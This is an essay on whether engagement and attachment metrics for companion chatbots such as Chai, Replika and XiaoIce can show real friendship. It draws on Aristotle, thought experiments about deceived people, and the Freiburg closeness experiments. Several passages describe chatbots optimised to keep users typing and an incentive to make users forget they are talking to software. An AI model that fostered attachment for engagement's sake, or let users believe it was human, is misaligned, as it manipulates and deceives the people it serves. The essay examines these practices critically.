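# Counterfeit friendship: why engagement and attachment metrics miss the good of relationships

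## What friendship is held to require and what the metrics record

Friendship is a personal relationship between people who each care about the other's welfare for the other's own sake. Philosophers have written about it since antiquity, and nearly all agree that one person cannot have a friendship alone. Companion apps are chatbots designed for ongoing social or romantic conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika, and more than 660 million users for XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014.

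The companies behind such products count how long users stay and how often they return. Psychologists ask users how close they feel and how much they would mind leaving. A user can score high on all of these in a counterfeit friendship, a relation that gives one party the signs and feelings of friendship but lacks a condition of friendship. Whether these measures can reveal the missing condition depends on what friendship requires and whose state each measure records.

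### Aristotle's three kinds of friendship

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that friendship requires goodwill, the wish that things go well for another person, and that this goodwill must be mutual and recognised by both people. People often wish well to strangers they believe to be good or useful, and a stranger may feel the same about them. Aristotle does not count such a pair as friends, because neither knows of the other's goodwill.

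This requirement includes two conditions, reciprocity and mutual regard. Reciprocity means that each party cares about the other and wishes them well. Mutual regard is more demanding because each party must also know that the other cares.

The eighth book of the work, which also circulates separately as Aristotle's *On Friendship*, divides friendships by the reason people have for loving each other:

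- Friends of use value each other for some advantage. Aristotle puts the tie between host and guest here.
- Friends of pleasure enjoy each other's company, as people enjoy a witty companion.
- Friends of character love each other for the people they are, and wish each other well for the other's sake.

Aristotle calls friendships based on usefulness or pleasure incidental, because each person loves the other for some benefit, and the friendship ends when the benefit does. Friendship based on character lasts as long as both friends remain good. It is rare and forms slowly, and he cites the proverb that people cannot know each other until they have eaten salt together. In his view, people who are quick to treat each other as friends want to be friends but are not yet friends.

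Aristotle attributes a mutual and recognised love to all three kinds of friendship, so a chatbot's pleasantness alone does not make it a friend of pleasure. He also remarks that a person can love a lifeless thing, whereas mutual love involves choice. In the ninth book he adds that someone who wishes others to prosper because he hopes to profit from them has goodwill towards himself, not towards them.

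Scholars disagree about how far the two incidental kinds of friendship fall short. Many read Aristotle as saying that friends of use and pleasure do not really care for each other's sake, so their friendship is deficient. John Cooper, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friendship*, disagrees. He argues that a friend's usefulness causes the goodwill but is not its aim, so even friends of use wish each other well for the other's own sake. If Cooper is right, the lesser friendships must meet a higher standard, and a relation that merely pleases one party falls further short of it.

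### The modern conditions and the disputes about them

Modern philosophers have mostly set aside friendships based on use or pleasure and tried to say what full friendship involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* sorts their accounts under mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity.

Almost every account of friendship holds that friends must care about each other. Caring includes sympathy, such as joy at a friend's success, and a readiness to act for the friend's good without an ulterior motive (David Velleman dissents on this point). The requirement that caring be mutual distinguishes friendship from love, which can go unreturned, whereas "unrequited friendship is senseless", in the encyclopedia's words. Some philosophers hold that people care about friends because of good qualities they find in them, while others hold that people confer value on their friends by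 caring about them.

Intimacy is much more contested. Laurence Thomas understands it as mutual self-disclosure, in which friends build a bond of trust by telling each other things they would tell nobody else. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett caricature this as "the secrets view". They think friends become close by sharing what they care about, and by letting each other shape their interests and how they see themselves. Nancy Sherman goes further and describes friends who deliberate together about how to live. Critics worry that such friends would lose some of their independence.

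Accounts of friendship also disagree about shared activity. Sherman considers a shared life central to friendship, while Thomas's account leaves little room for shared activity. Helping a neighbour build a fence so that he will later help paint the house does not count as shared activity in this sense, because friends must pursue the activity partly for the sake of doing it together.

Authenticity is a further condition, meaning that the care a person shows must be real and not performed for another end. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, a prize essay from Oxford, gives an obsessive fan's relation to a celebrity as an example of one that lacks mutuality, and Othello's relation to Iago as an example of one that lacks authenticity. He notes that philosophers accept the authenticity condition less widely than the mutuality condition.

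Several defenders of friendship with AI systems argue for a less demanding standard. Nick Munn and Dan Weijers reject authenticity as a requirement and ask for positive intentions and mostly rewarding interactions. Helen Ryland treats mutual goodwill as the necessary condition. John Danaher argues that people judge human friends only by consistent performance, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a robot. Prvulovich replies that people have other evidence, because they know from their own case that humans have feelings and know in outline how a language model works, much as a theatre audience knows it is watching actors. Most of these defenders still require reciprocity but disagree about what satisfies it. Measuring friendship even by these less demanding standards therefore requires examining the AI as well as the user.

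Drawing on Aristotle, the psychologist Fowers (2025) argues that people can pursue and obtain friendship, like justice or democracy, only with others, whereas a person could in principle earn a degree or save for retirement alone. Friendship is therefore a relational good, meaning that it consists in how two or more parties relate to each other and not in the state of one of them.

### What one side of a friendship can report

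If friendship is relational, one party's sincere report of it may be wrong, even when both are people. Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016) measured how often this happens in *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* They asked 84 students on a management course to score every classmate from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends"), with 3 meaning "Friend". Each student also predicted how every classmate would score them.

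Students expected the classmates they named as friends to name them back in 94% of cases (1,273 of 1,353), but 53% of friendship ties (413 of 775) were mutual. The scores students gave correlated at 0.95 with the scores they expected back, but at only 0.36 with the scores they actually received.

The 53% is the share of friendship pairs that were mutual, but newspapers misread it as the share of a person's friends who like them. As the reviewer Sean Murphy explains in The Conversation's *Research Check*, a mutual pair contains two correct nominations and a one-sided pair contains one mistaken nomination, so students who named a friend were right about 70% of the time (826 of 1,188). The expectation figure is based on 1,353 nominations, so the two percentages don't cover quite the same set. Still, the fair comparison is between an expectation of 94% and a return of roughly 70%.

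The Conversation also lists the study's limits: the class was small, the researchers chose the cut-off for "friend", and the question asked people to name friends, which is different from liking them. But Almaatouq and colleagues found that between 34% and 53% of reported friendships were mutual in five other sets of survey data, so the gap is not unique to this class.

In one of those sets, participants rated themselves closer to partners in mutual friendships (4.7 on a scale from 0 to 7) than to partners in one-sided ones (3.9). Felt closeness is therefore a weak indicator of whether a friendship is mutual.

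The same group of people took part in a fitness experiment in which phones logged each participant's activity and some participants had two "buddies" who could see their progress. Among 76 participants, activity rose more when participant and buddy had named each other as friends. It also rose when only the buddy had named the participant. When only the participant had named the buddy, the researchers found no significant effect. In this small sample, the influence depended on how the buddy saw the friendship, which a questionnaire given only to the participant would have missed.

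### Engagement metrics

An engagement metric is a count of use. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the ones that the companion app Chai used at the time:

- Mean conversation length is the number of messages that users send, divided by the number of sessions.
- Retry rate is the fraction of the chatbot's replies that users ask it to generate again.
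- Star rating is the fraction of ratings that reach a chosen number of stars. Chai requested ratings for 5% of replies.
- Day-30 retention is the fraction of users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

They describe retention as the metric that commercial companies often try to optimise, and conversation length as easier to collect because it doesn't require a month's wait.

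Microsoft made a similar choice for XiaoIce. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed conversation turns per session as the measure of success for social chatbots. They reported an average of 23, which they said was higher than in human conversations. The longest session in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, and *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents such sessions as evidence of the chatbot's value in users' daily lives. The person may have valued every hour, but one would also expect a session that long from someone in distress or unable to stop, and the number of turns does not distinguish between these cases.

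Engagement metrics can also conflict with each other. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the most sessions exchanged fewer messages per session, and the 10% with the longest sessions came back less often. A designer who wants "more engagement" therefore has to choose which number to raise, even before considering friendship.

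All of these figures describe the user's conduct. A chatbot answers every message, so the length of a session depends on when the user stops. A long conversation between two people is at least weak evidence that both wanted to continue, because either could have left, but a long session provides no such evidence about the chatbot.

### Attachment metrics and the four markers

An attachment metric is a measure of one party's bond. Most come from attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers and which psychologists later extended to adults. The theory describes a system that stress or discomfort sets off and that moves a person to seek out someone protective. De Freitas names four markers of such a tie and argues that users of companion apps show all of them:

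- Seeking nearness (proximity maintenance) is a lasting wish to stay physically or psychologically close. Some Replika users keep the app open while they work. In one survey, Replika users rated their companion closer than every human relationship on the list except a family member.
- Distress at separation is the sadness, grief and longing that follow absence or loss.
- A safe haven is a source of comfort to which the person turns when upset.
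- A secure base gives the person enough felt security to explore and act independently elsewhere. De Freitas considers the evidence for this marker the most tentative of the four.

Researchers measure the markers by asking users questions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), the core measure of attachment was how sad participants felt each week when conversations ended, alongside perceived understanding, reliance and self-disclosure. Other scales measure a person's general attachment style. According to *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), psychologists commonly measure adult attachment by anxiety about rejection and avoidance of intimacy. On a loneliness scale, respondents report how lonely they feel.

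Other researchers doubt that these methods establish even attachment. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) argue that high engagement or long interaction is not enough to infer it. They cite an early study in which infants did not reliably attach to the adult who gave them most of their routine care. Attachment in the strict sense requires treating the attachment figure as a safe haven in distress and a secure base for exploration, and researchers have to observe both in behaviour.

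Khan and Blagrove point to one review in which all thirty studies of human–robot attachment relied on subjective measures and sixteen lasted less than a day. Another review found that 71 works on machine companionship measured more than fifty variables. Khan and Blagrove also object to combining the components of attachment into a single score, because security, preference for a particular partner and bodily calming depend on separate mechanisms and need not rise together.

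The proposed remedy is to test whether a person prefers one agent to an available alternative, and whether that agent's presence changes the person's stress response. The proposal includes the stress response because designers can easily produce preference. A chatbot that remembers a user's name and history, for example, will seem irreplaceable. Better tests of this kind would establish whether the user has a bond with the agent, but not whether anyone has a bond with the user.

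This limit comes from the concept of attachment itself, since a person can be fully attached to something that has no regard for them. De Freitas acknowledges that people form attachments without any mutual relationship, for example to celebrities and objects. Khan and Blagrove mention research holding that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment, although God in that research does not reciprocate in any observable way.

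The word "reciprocal" can obscure this. De Freitas applies it to AI companions in a table that compares them with pets, celebrities and humans, and defines it as the ability to respond contingently to the individual. A chatbot plainly has that ability, but reciprocity as a condition of friendship means that each friend cares about the other, which contingent replies do not establish.

The following table sets out whose state or conduct each measure records.

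| Measure | What it records | Whose state or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | Messages the user sends in a session | The user's |
| Retention | Whether the user comes back | The user's |
| Retry rate and star rating | The user's verdict on replies | The user's |
| Closeness scale | How close the respondent feels | The respondent's |
| Loneliness scale | How lonely the respondent feels | The respondent's |
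| Anxiety and avoidance scales | The respondent's general attachment style | The respondent's |
| Four attachment markers | Seeking nearness, distress at separation, safe haven, secure base | The attached party's |
| Stress response in the partner's presence | Heart rate, skin conductance, cortisol | The attached party's |
| Synchrony | Coupled timing of movement, speech or bodily rhythms | Both parties', though strangers also show it |
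| Two-way friendship nomination | Whether each names the other as a friend | Both parties' |

Only the last two rows include the second party, and only the nominations give evidence of how each regards the other. Even the nominations leave out part of mutual regard, because two students who name each other may not know that the other has done so. Almaatouq and colleagues therefore needed the separate question about expectations.

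### Proxies, Goodhart's law and displacement

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. Proxies are unavoidable, and a one-sided proxy for friendship can work reasonably well in ordinary life. Aristotle saw that friends of character need time together, and people tend to give their free time to those they like. Hours spent together are a fair sign of friendship as long as friendship is one of the main reasons people spend them together.

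Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as an indicator once people make it a target. Someone who wants the number to rise looks for anything that raises it, and improving what the number used to indicate is only one way to do that, often a difficult one. Optimisation pressure is the intensity of this search, whether through training, testing variants or commercial selection.

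Chai's method is an example of such a search. Irvine and colleagues began with a language model that they had trained further on novels and other literature. They then automatically labelled each of the chatbot's replies in a large set of users' conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote again afterwards. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict this label. When a user sent a new message, the system generated several candidate replies and displayed the one with the highest predicted score. In live tests against the chatbot without the reward model, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

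Irvine and colleagues regard entertainment and engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot, so this was a success by their own standard. But Chai's chatbots also play friends and mentors. The reward model favours whatever kept people typing, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes users who wrote again out of interest from those who did so out of worry or habit.

Zhou and colleagues, who designed XiaoIce, note that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation because the user has to explain. They therefore averaged conversation length over one to six months, reasoning that few people return to a boring chatbot. This is a sensible protection against tricks that raise engagement today and lower it later, but it doesn't protect against a method that raises engagement for months without doing the user any good, because the long-run average still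 measures only use.

These counts do not record one possible harm, displacement, in which a substitute draws time, attention or motivation away from relationships with people. De Freitas describes several ways this could happen. The substitute may satisfy the wish for company, spare the user the unpredictability of other people, or absorb care that the user would otherwise have given to someone else. He considers the evidence unsettled. An app's log could not settle the question, because it records an hour of use the same way whether the user would otherwise have spent it with a friend or watching television.

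The claim that a metric is a poor sign of friendship at any given moment is easily confused with the claim that it becomes a worse sign once a system is optimised for it, but the two need different evidence. To test the first, researchers must compare the metric with independent information about both parties, as Almaatouq and colleagues did. Testing the second requires measuring both the metric and the good it stands for before and after optimisation, or under weaker and stronger pressure to optimise, to see whether they change together.

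The second claim also applies differently to different products. On a social platform, users interact with other people, so a count of their interactions may begin as a fair sign of friendship and become less reliable. With a companion app, if the chatbot has no regard for the user, the count is no evidence of mutual regard from the start, so it cannot become a worse sign of it. Optimisation can still weaken the link between the count and the user's own welfare, including the user's friendships with other people.

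## The friend who is only pretending

If a chatbot has no regard for its user, a user who feels cared for is mistaken in much the same way as someone whose human friend is pretending. Long before chatbots existed, some philosophers asked what is wrong with pretending to be someone's friend, and others asked whether a person who never discovers the pretence is worse off. The answer to the second question determines how much we can learn about the good of being loved from a record of someone's feelings.

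### False friends and false coins

Aristotle discusses false friends in *Of the dissolution of friendships*, a chapter in the ninth book of *The Nicomachean Ethics*. He writes that people complain when a friend who loved them for profit or pleasure pretended to love them for their character. If a man assumed he was loved for his character without any encouragement from his friend, he has only himself to blame. But if his friend's pretence misled him, he has a fair complaint, and a stronger one than people have against counterfeiters, because friendship is more precious than money.

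The pretender in this passage may well be a lesser kind of friend who passes himself off as a friend of character. He may have been pleasant and useful throughout, but Aristotle objects that he misrepresented his reasons for the friendship.

How much such a lie matters depends on the kind of friendship. In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher writes that his tennis partner could lie about his job, family and education without really affecting the pleasure of their games. The same lies from a friend of character would be much worse. A record of enjoyment would therefore cover most of what the tennis friendship offers Danaher, but miss much of what a friend of character offers.

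The philosopher Alexis Elder has applied Aristotle's comparison to sociable robots, which are built to keep people company, in a journal article, *False friends and false coinage* (2016), and in a guest post for a philosophy blog. In the post, Elder (2016) discusses Paro, a robotic seal that keeps nursing-home residents company, and NAO, a small humanoid robot that holds people's hands and fetches small items. She accepts research suggesting that such robots make patients feel less lonely and reduce physical signs of stress.

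She worries that a painkiller or a hot shower can also relieve feelings of loneliness without giving the patient any company. Many residents of long-term care are confused and would have difficulty telling a friend from a convincing imitation. She thinks carers who cause such patients to believe they have friends are counterfeiting something more important than money.

Elder therefore asks carers to treat a patient's feeling of loneliness separately from social isolation, which is whether the patient has anyone. A nursing home that relied on a loneliness scale alone could count the robot as a success while its residents remained as isolated as before. Dan, a commenter on her post, feared that relatives would visit less if they thought the robots were taking care of everything, and Elder agreed that they would be making a mistake.

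She doesn't object to the robots themselves. Toy money is harmless, she points out, but it would be wrong to use Monopoly money to convince a confused patient that he was earning wages, even if he never tried to spend it. She recommends designs that are unlikely to fool anyone. Paro is a good example because people rarely meet seals, whereas a realistic robot baby might confuse a patient with dementia. In *Robot Friends for Autistic Children*, she extends the comparison to therapeutic robots and concludes that careful design and responsible use can reduce the hazard and that the therapies are promising.

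### The deceived businessman

An impostor can wrong someone without making that person's life go worse, so Aristotle's complaint leaves the second question open. The philosopher Shelly Kagan discusses a case that addresses it directly. A businessman dies content, believing that his family and colleagues loved him. They were only pretending, and he never found out.

Suppose that a second man had the same career, the same conversations and the same feelings, and that his family and colleagues did love him. The argument then runs as follows:

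1. The businessman's experiences matched those of the loved man throughout.
2. The businessman's life nevertheless went worse.
3. The difference in value between the two lives therefore cannot come from their experiences.
4. The lives differ only in how other people regarded the two men, so the good of being loved is not a state of experience.
5. A measure of experience would give both men the same score, so no such measure can fix the value of being loved.

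The first step is true by stipulation. In real life a pretence usually shows somewhere, such as in a missed birthday or a cold reply, but the stipulation rules out all such clues. The third and fourth steps follow from the first two, and the fifth applies them to measurement. Almost all the disagreement is about the second step.

Hedonists reject the second step because they hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person who lives it. Kagan (1992), in *The limits of well-being*, treats hedonism as one answer to a broader question about which facts make up a person's good. Some theories count only pleasure and the absence of pain, some add other mental states, and some also include facts that are not mental states. The businessman and the loved man share every mental state, so anyone who accepts the second step must adopt a theory of the third kind.

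In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit imagines a person who strongly wants not to be deceived. On a view he calls Preference-Hedonism, only preferences about features of life that the person can detect by introspection count, so it is enough for them to believe that nobody is deceiving them. On what he calls the Success Theory, all of a person's preferences about their own life count, so their life goes worse if that belief is false.

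Parfit also shows why the theory needs a limit. If fulfilling any desire counted, then someone who once met a sick stranger and wished them well would have a better life if the stranger recovered, even without ever hearing about it. Parfit finds this implausible. The attitudes of the businessman's wife and children seem to be part of his life in a way that the stranger's health is not part of the well-wisher's, although the exact boundary is hard to draw.

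Other philosophers would say that friendship is good for people whether or not they want it. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives one reason to prefer this view to a theory based on desires, which is that some desires are so strange that satisfying them would be no benefit. Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, explores a mixed view, in which people are well off when they take pleasure in objective goods that they really possess. The businessman falls short on this view because he lacked the good he took pleasure in, and so would someone whose family loved him but who took no pleasure in it. A questionnaire about feelings can therefore reasonably supply part of the information needed to judge how well off someone is.

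Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a similar, better-known case, in which an experience machine could give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought people would have reason to refuse it. But the machine takes away work, action and contact with reality all at once, so a refusal could have several causes. The businessman ran a real firm and spoke to real people, and lacked only their love, so his case is a more direct test of what love adds.

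Feeling loved can still be evidence of love among people who rarely pretend, but Goodhart's law applies wherever someone can profit by producing that feeling without the love. A company that selects chatbot replies for their effect on users can profit this way, even if nobody there intends to deceive.

### Replies from the hedonist's side

A hedonist can argue that readers misjudge the case because they cannot really believe its stipulation that the lie will never be discovered. Lies tend to come out in ordinary life, and discovering this one would be devastating, so readers may still be responding to that risk.

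Making the judgement after the man's death removes the risk, since he can no longer learn anything. There is some evidence that people still judge lives by facts of this sort. In *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009), undergraduates read short life stories in two versions, one ending at death and one continuing with a reversal of fortune afterwards. The later events affected how good the students thought the lives were.

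However, the same experiment gives the hedonist some help. Events after a person's death also affected how happy the students considered the life, although such events cannot change how the person felt. The students apparently did not separate how a life felt from how good they judged it overall. Readers who say that the businessman's life went worse may also be mixing the two.

Another hedonist reply is that people who refuse Nozick's machine might simply be biased toward the life they already have. One can test for this by reversing the case and asking people whether they would leave if they learned they had been in a machine all along. The businessman's case is less exposed to this bias because the reader compares two finished lives from outside, and nobody has to give up one for the other. The reversal also doesn't work on him, because telling him about the deception would change his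 experiences, so they would no longer match the loved man's. A weaker form of the reply survives, since people are used to false friends who exploit or abandon them and may carry that expectation into a case where neither happens.

Elder's version excludes some of these harms. She asks readers to choose between two lives and tells them they will forget the choice once the life begins. In the "Truman Show" life, their friends are actors who never exploit them or betray a confidence, but neither care for them nor enjoy their company. In the "Genuine" life, their closest friends are what they seem. She guesses that most people would choose the Genuine life.

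Dan, the commenter who worried about visits, thought this choice was rigged. The two lives are identical except that one contains something that might be valuable. Even someone nearly sure that hedonism is true should take the life with the possible bonus, so the choice reveals very little about how much genuine friendship is worth. He also asked how something a person never experiences could make their life worse.

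Dan is right that the choice doesn't measure friendship's value. In Elder's case, the Genuine life has no drawback, such as somewhat less enjoyment overall. If it did, the choice would reveal more, because someone nearly certain of hedonism would have a reason to refuse that life.

Elder answers that the intuition is only one of several observations to explain. People also want their friends to act from the right motives, and they value reciprocity. The simple hypothesis that people care whether others care about them explains all of these observations. A hedonist can also explain each one, for instance by saying that people hedge against the chance that hedonism is false, but the explanations become more complicated as they accumulate. This is an inference to the best explanation, and Elder accepts that it is not a deductive proof.

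One can also grant that the businessman's life went worse but deny that he was worse off. Kagan has explored this distinction between a person and a life. Someone who accepts it could hold that being loved makes a life better without increasing the welfare of the person who lives it. A complete measure of the businessman's experience might then capture his welfare but miss one way in which the other man's life was better.

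Philosophers have not settled the matter, and a convinced hedonist can still reject the second step. But hedonism offers little support for the metrics companies use. Session length and thirty-day retention don't measure what a hedonist needs to know, which is how much pleasure and pain a person has over a whole life, including the effects on their other relationships.

Nursing home residents often have worse alternatives than those in the thought experiment. Another commenter, Christina, pointed out that many of them are choosing between pretend friends and no friends. Elder replied that a harmful deception might sometimes be the best option, since relieving loneliness has health benefits. Even then, she wants carers to recognise that the deception is harmful and to reduce it where they can.

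### What a friend has to have

Critics of artificial friendship argue that a chatbot is incapable of caring, unlike the businessman's family, who could have loved him but did not.

The philosopher Grace Helton makes this case in two guest posts on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, sets out what she calls the caring constraint. Under this constraint, friends must care about each other, as is usually required, and their caring must also dispose each of them to provide care for the other's own sake.

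She thinks that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, fail this constraint from both directions. A chatbot can provide a kind of care, because its words may comfort someone. But it does not care about that person, because it has no consciousness, passions or values of its own.

More surprisingly, Helton argues that the human fails too. Someone who services a car or stores records properly is looking after them, but a car does well or badly only relative to what people want from it or what kind of artefact it is. She calls such interests derivative. If a language model has only derivative interests, even a devoted user cannot act for the model's own sake, because nothing would count as doing so. Helton rejects defining the disposition to care purely by the user's psychology, because that would lose part of what makes friendship mutual.

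Helton's argument depends on the premise that current models have no interests of their own, which commenters disputed. One asked why having desires would not be enough to have interests, and how she could be confident that the models have none. Helton agreed with another commenter that the models' behavior can be explained without desires. She added that the human visual system also learns and makes predictions in complex ways, yet nobody should attribute desires to it. She suspects that desires require feelings or sensory experience. A reader who disagrees with her about desires has little reason to accept her conclusion.

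To establish a friendship on Elder's view, a researcher would need evidence that the robot cares, and Elder allows that a future robot might. On Helton's view, the researcher would also need to know whether the chatbot is the sort of thing that can be benefited for its own sake. Without that knowledge, a questionnaire showing that users sincerely care for their chatbots would not establish even the human side of a friendship.

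In her second post, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton (2026) argues that some of these relationships are bad in themselves. She calls a relationship a pseudo-friendship when a person tries to exercise their capacity for friendship with a chatbot. The attempt must fail, and she thinks it is bad for a person to be thwarted in such a central capacity, much as it is bad when someone blocks their way along the pavement. A lonely person may get enough relief to make the relationship worthwhile overall, but she thinks the loss should still be counted.

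One commenter, Luke, doubted this. If a man ties his legs together on purpose, he can't walk, but he has done himself no wrong. Likewise, someone who knows that a chatbot cannot be a friend and uses it to feel less lonely seems to get what they wanted. Helton's definition covers some such people, because she thinks a person can judge correctly that a chatbot doesn't care and still constantly experience the relationship as mutual. Luke suggested that the real harm might be a gradual loss of social skills, which researchers could at least look for.

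Helton's definition also makes pseudo-friendship hard to detect from usage data. She excludes a shy person who talks to a chatbot to practise social skills, because that person is not attempting friendship. But the shy person might use the same app for as many hours as the pseudo-friend.

Critics often rely on the requirement that a friend have feelings, which Dan Weijers and Nick Munn reject. In *Human-AI friendship* (2022), they argue that feelings are a proxy for what matters in friendship, which is caring intentions and behaviour. They imagine Shelly and Sam, who wish their friend Charlie equally well. Shelly is very emotional and Sam is not. When Charlie is bereaved, Shelly may be too distraught to help, while Sam turns up and supports him. They also mention people with depersonalisation disorder, who may know that they love their families without feeling it. It would be harsh to say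 that such people cannot be anyone's friend.

Their own two conditions for friendship, positive intentions and mostly rewarding interactions, still exclude some pretenders. The intentions must be mutual, which rules out a con artist who spends enjoyable months with a victim he plans to rob, even if he feels sorry for the victim. They agree with Elder and Helton that a person can see every sign of friendship and still be mistaken about having a friend.

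They then argue that chatbots can meet both conditions, because a system that has a person's ends among its goals is functionally no different from a friend with the relevant beliefs and desires. They answer the objection that the system was merely programmed to care by arguing that genes and upbringing program human preferences too. They conclude that Replika is already a friend to some of its users.

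If this account is right, we can find out whether a chatbot is a friend by examining what its makers trained it to pursue. Weijers and Munn describe Replika as programmed to benefit its users. But their evidence comes mainly from users' comments in social media groups and an earlier analysis of users' experiences, which are better evidence about the users than about the software's goals. Chai's reward model favoured replies after which users wrote again. A system selected this way pursues continued conversation, and it pursues the user's good only to the extent that the two coincide. By Weijers and Munn's own standard, it might resemble the con artist more than the friend.

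Their second condition reintroduces engagement metrics. They treat the fact that thousands of people keep using Replika, though free to stop, as evidence that users find it rewarding. They also suggest that users' positive ratings could count as the chatbot's rewards. A positive rating would then be evidence both that the user enjoyed the conversation and that the chatbot did, so this measure of mutual reward would contain no independent information about the chatbot.

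Danaher argues that people judge human friends by consistent performance. By that standard, researchers would examine the chatbot's conduct over time, including occasions when helping the user conflicts with keeping the user online. This is a more demanding test than asking how close the user feels. Prvulovich doubts that good conduct and good intentions are enough for friendship, because a nurse or a teacher may have both without being a friend. He suggests that people value a friend partly for having singled them out. An app that extends the same goodwill to every subscriber would not single anyone out, however well it behaved.

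He also describes Hendrik Kempt's position that the philosophical debate is largely irrelevant to people who already regard an AI as their friend. Of the positions in this dispute, it comes closest to letting the user's report settle the question. Prvulovich objects that one side's experience can be mistaken, as the businessman's was.

Some critics try to avoid the argument about whether machines can care. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) note that defenders of AI friendship can accept one-sided relationships as a new category of friendship. Lott and Hasselberger deny on other grounds that people can be friends with AI agents. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being, takes a milder view in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*. She holds that companion chatbots cannot be ideal friends because they cannot care, at least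 at present, but that a friendship need not be ideal to be good for something. If she is right, user-side measures can help show what a chatbot is good for, as long as nobody reads them as evidence of mutual care.

### The Freiburg experiments

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) at the University of Freiburg tested how easily people come to feel close to a partner that is not what it seems. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, they report two randomised experiments with 492 students aged 18 to 35 at German universities. They used the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions, and adapted it to a text exchange of about fifteen minutes.

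Participants thought they were writing to a live partner, but the researchers had collected all the replies in advance. Three men and three women had answered the questions in a laboratory, believing each would be matched with someone else in the room. The researchers also gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, a one-sentence prompt to invent six students and answer as them. To make the exchange seem live, they added a virtual waiting room and random pauses of three to ten seconds.

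In the first experiment, all participants were told that their partner was human. They answered either eight small-talk questions or eight deep-talk questions about subjects such as their most treasured memory. The second experiment used only deep talk and added groups who were told that their partner was an AI, including some who were actually reading human replies. Afterwards, participants chose one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from barely related to heavily overlapping, to show how close they felt to their partner.

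| Conversation | Label participants saw | Human-written replies | AI-written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Deep talk | AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The figures in the last row are estimates calculated from the averages Kleinert and colleagues report for each label and source. They predicted that people would feel closer to human partners, especially in deep talk. Instead, the AI's replies produced more closeness than human replies in deep talk when participants believed they came from a person. The human advantage in small talk was not statistically significant.

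The full title of the paper adds that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", and the averages fit that description. But the statistical support for "only" is weak, because the AI's advantage was not significantly larger under the human label than under the AI label (p = 0.155). The evidence for an effect of the label itself is better. Across both sources, participants in deep talk averaged 4.17 when they thought the partner was human and 3.72 when they thought it was an AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

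The AI probably succeeded because its replies appeared to disclose more, which is awkward for anyone who uses closeness as a sign of friendship. The researchers measured self-disclosure by using software to count how many of the words in each set of replies referred to the self, emotions or social life. The AI's deep-talk replies scored 38.0 and the human replies 32.3. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, although the correlation was modest (0.24) and the comparison covered only twelve partners. PaLM 2 had made up the students it wrote as, so the treasured memories in its replies belonged to nobody. Laurence Thomas's account of intimacy requires friends to reveal themselves to each other, and in the exchanges with the AI only the participants could do that.

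The people who wrote the human replies never read anything the participants wrote, and even the name and home town that introduced each "human" partner came from the AI's invented biographies. No participant in any group had a partner with any regard for them. Yet average closeness rose by roughly one point in every group between the introductory questions and the end of the conversation. Participants learned the truth by email two weeks after data collection ended. Until then they were in a very mild version of the businessman's position, which their ratings did not reveal.

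Participants also wrote more when they believed their partner was human, averaging 198 words against 182 when the partner was labelled an AI, and those who wrote more felt closer. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. The result suggests that a company that optimises for message length has an incentive to make users forget they are talking to software.

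The experiments have limits. A fifteen-minute exchange can create a first impression, but friendship takes much longer. The partners could not respond to anything the participants said. This may have disadvantaged the humans, who might do better when actively trying to build a relationship. The sample excluded people with mental health problems, who may be among those most affected by companion apps. PaLM 2 was already outdated when the paper appeared, and the researchers suggest that newer models might do better. They had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but almost half of the participants transferred the maximum amount, so the game could not distinguish the groups.

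Other researchers found that the label mattered less. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn first asked 801 people to share good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. Some partners responded more supportively than others. How participants felt afterwards depended on how the partner responded, not on whether they thought it was human. In a second study, 201 people gained more social connection from a supportive conversation with ChatGPT than from one with a less supportive human, a comparison that favours ChatGPT by design.

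The results may differ because of the task. A person sharing good news mainly wants a warm reaction, which a chatbot can give without pretending to be human. The Freiburg questions invite two people to get to know each other, which is harder when a person believes their partner is a machine. The researchers also asked about different things, feelings after the conversation in one case and closeness to the partner in the other, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

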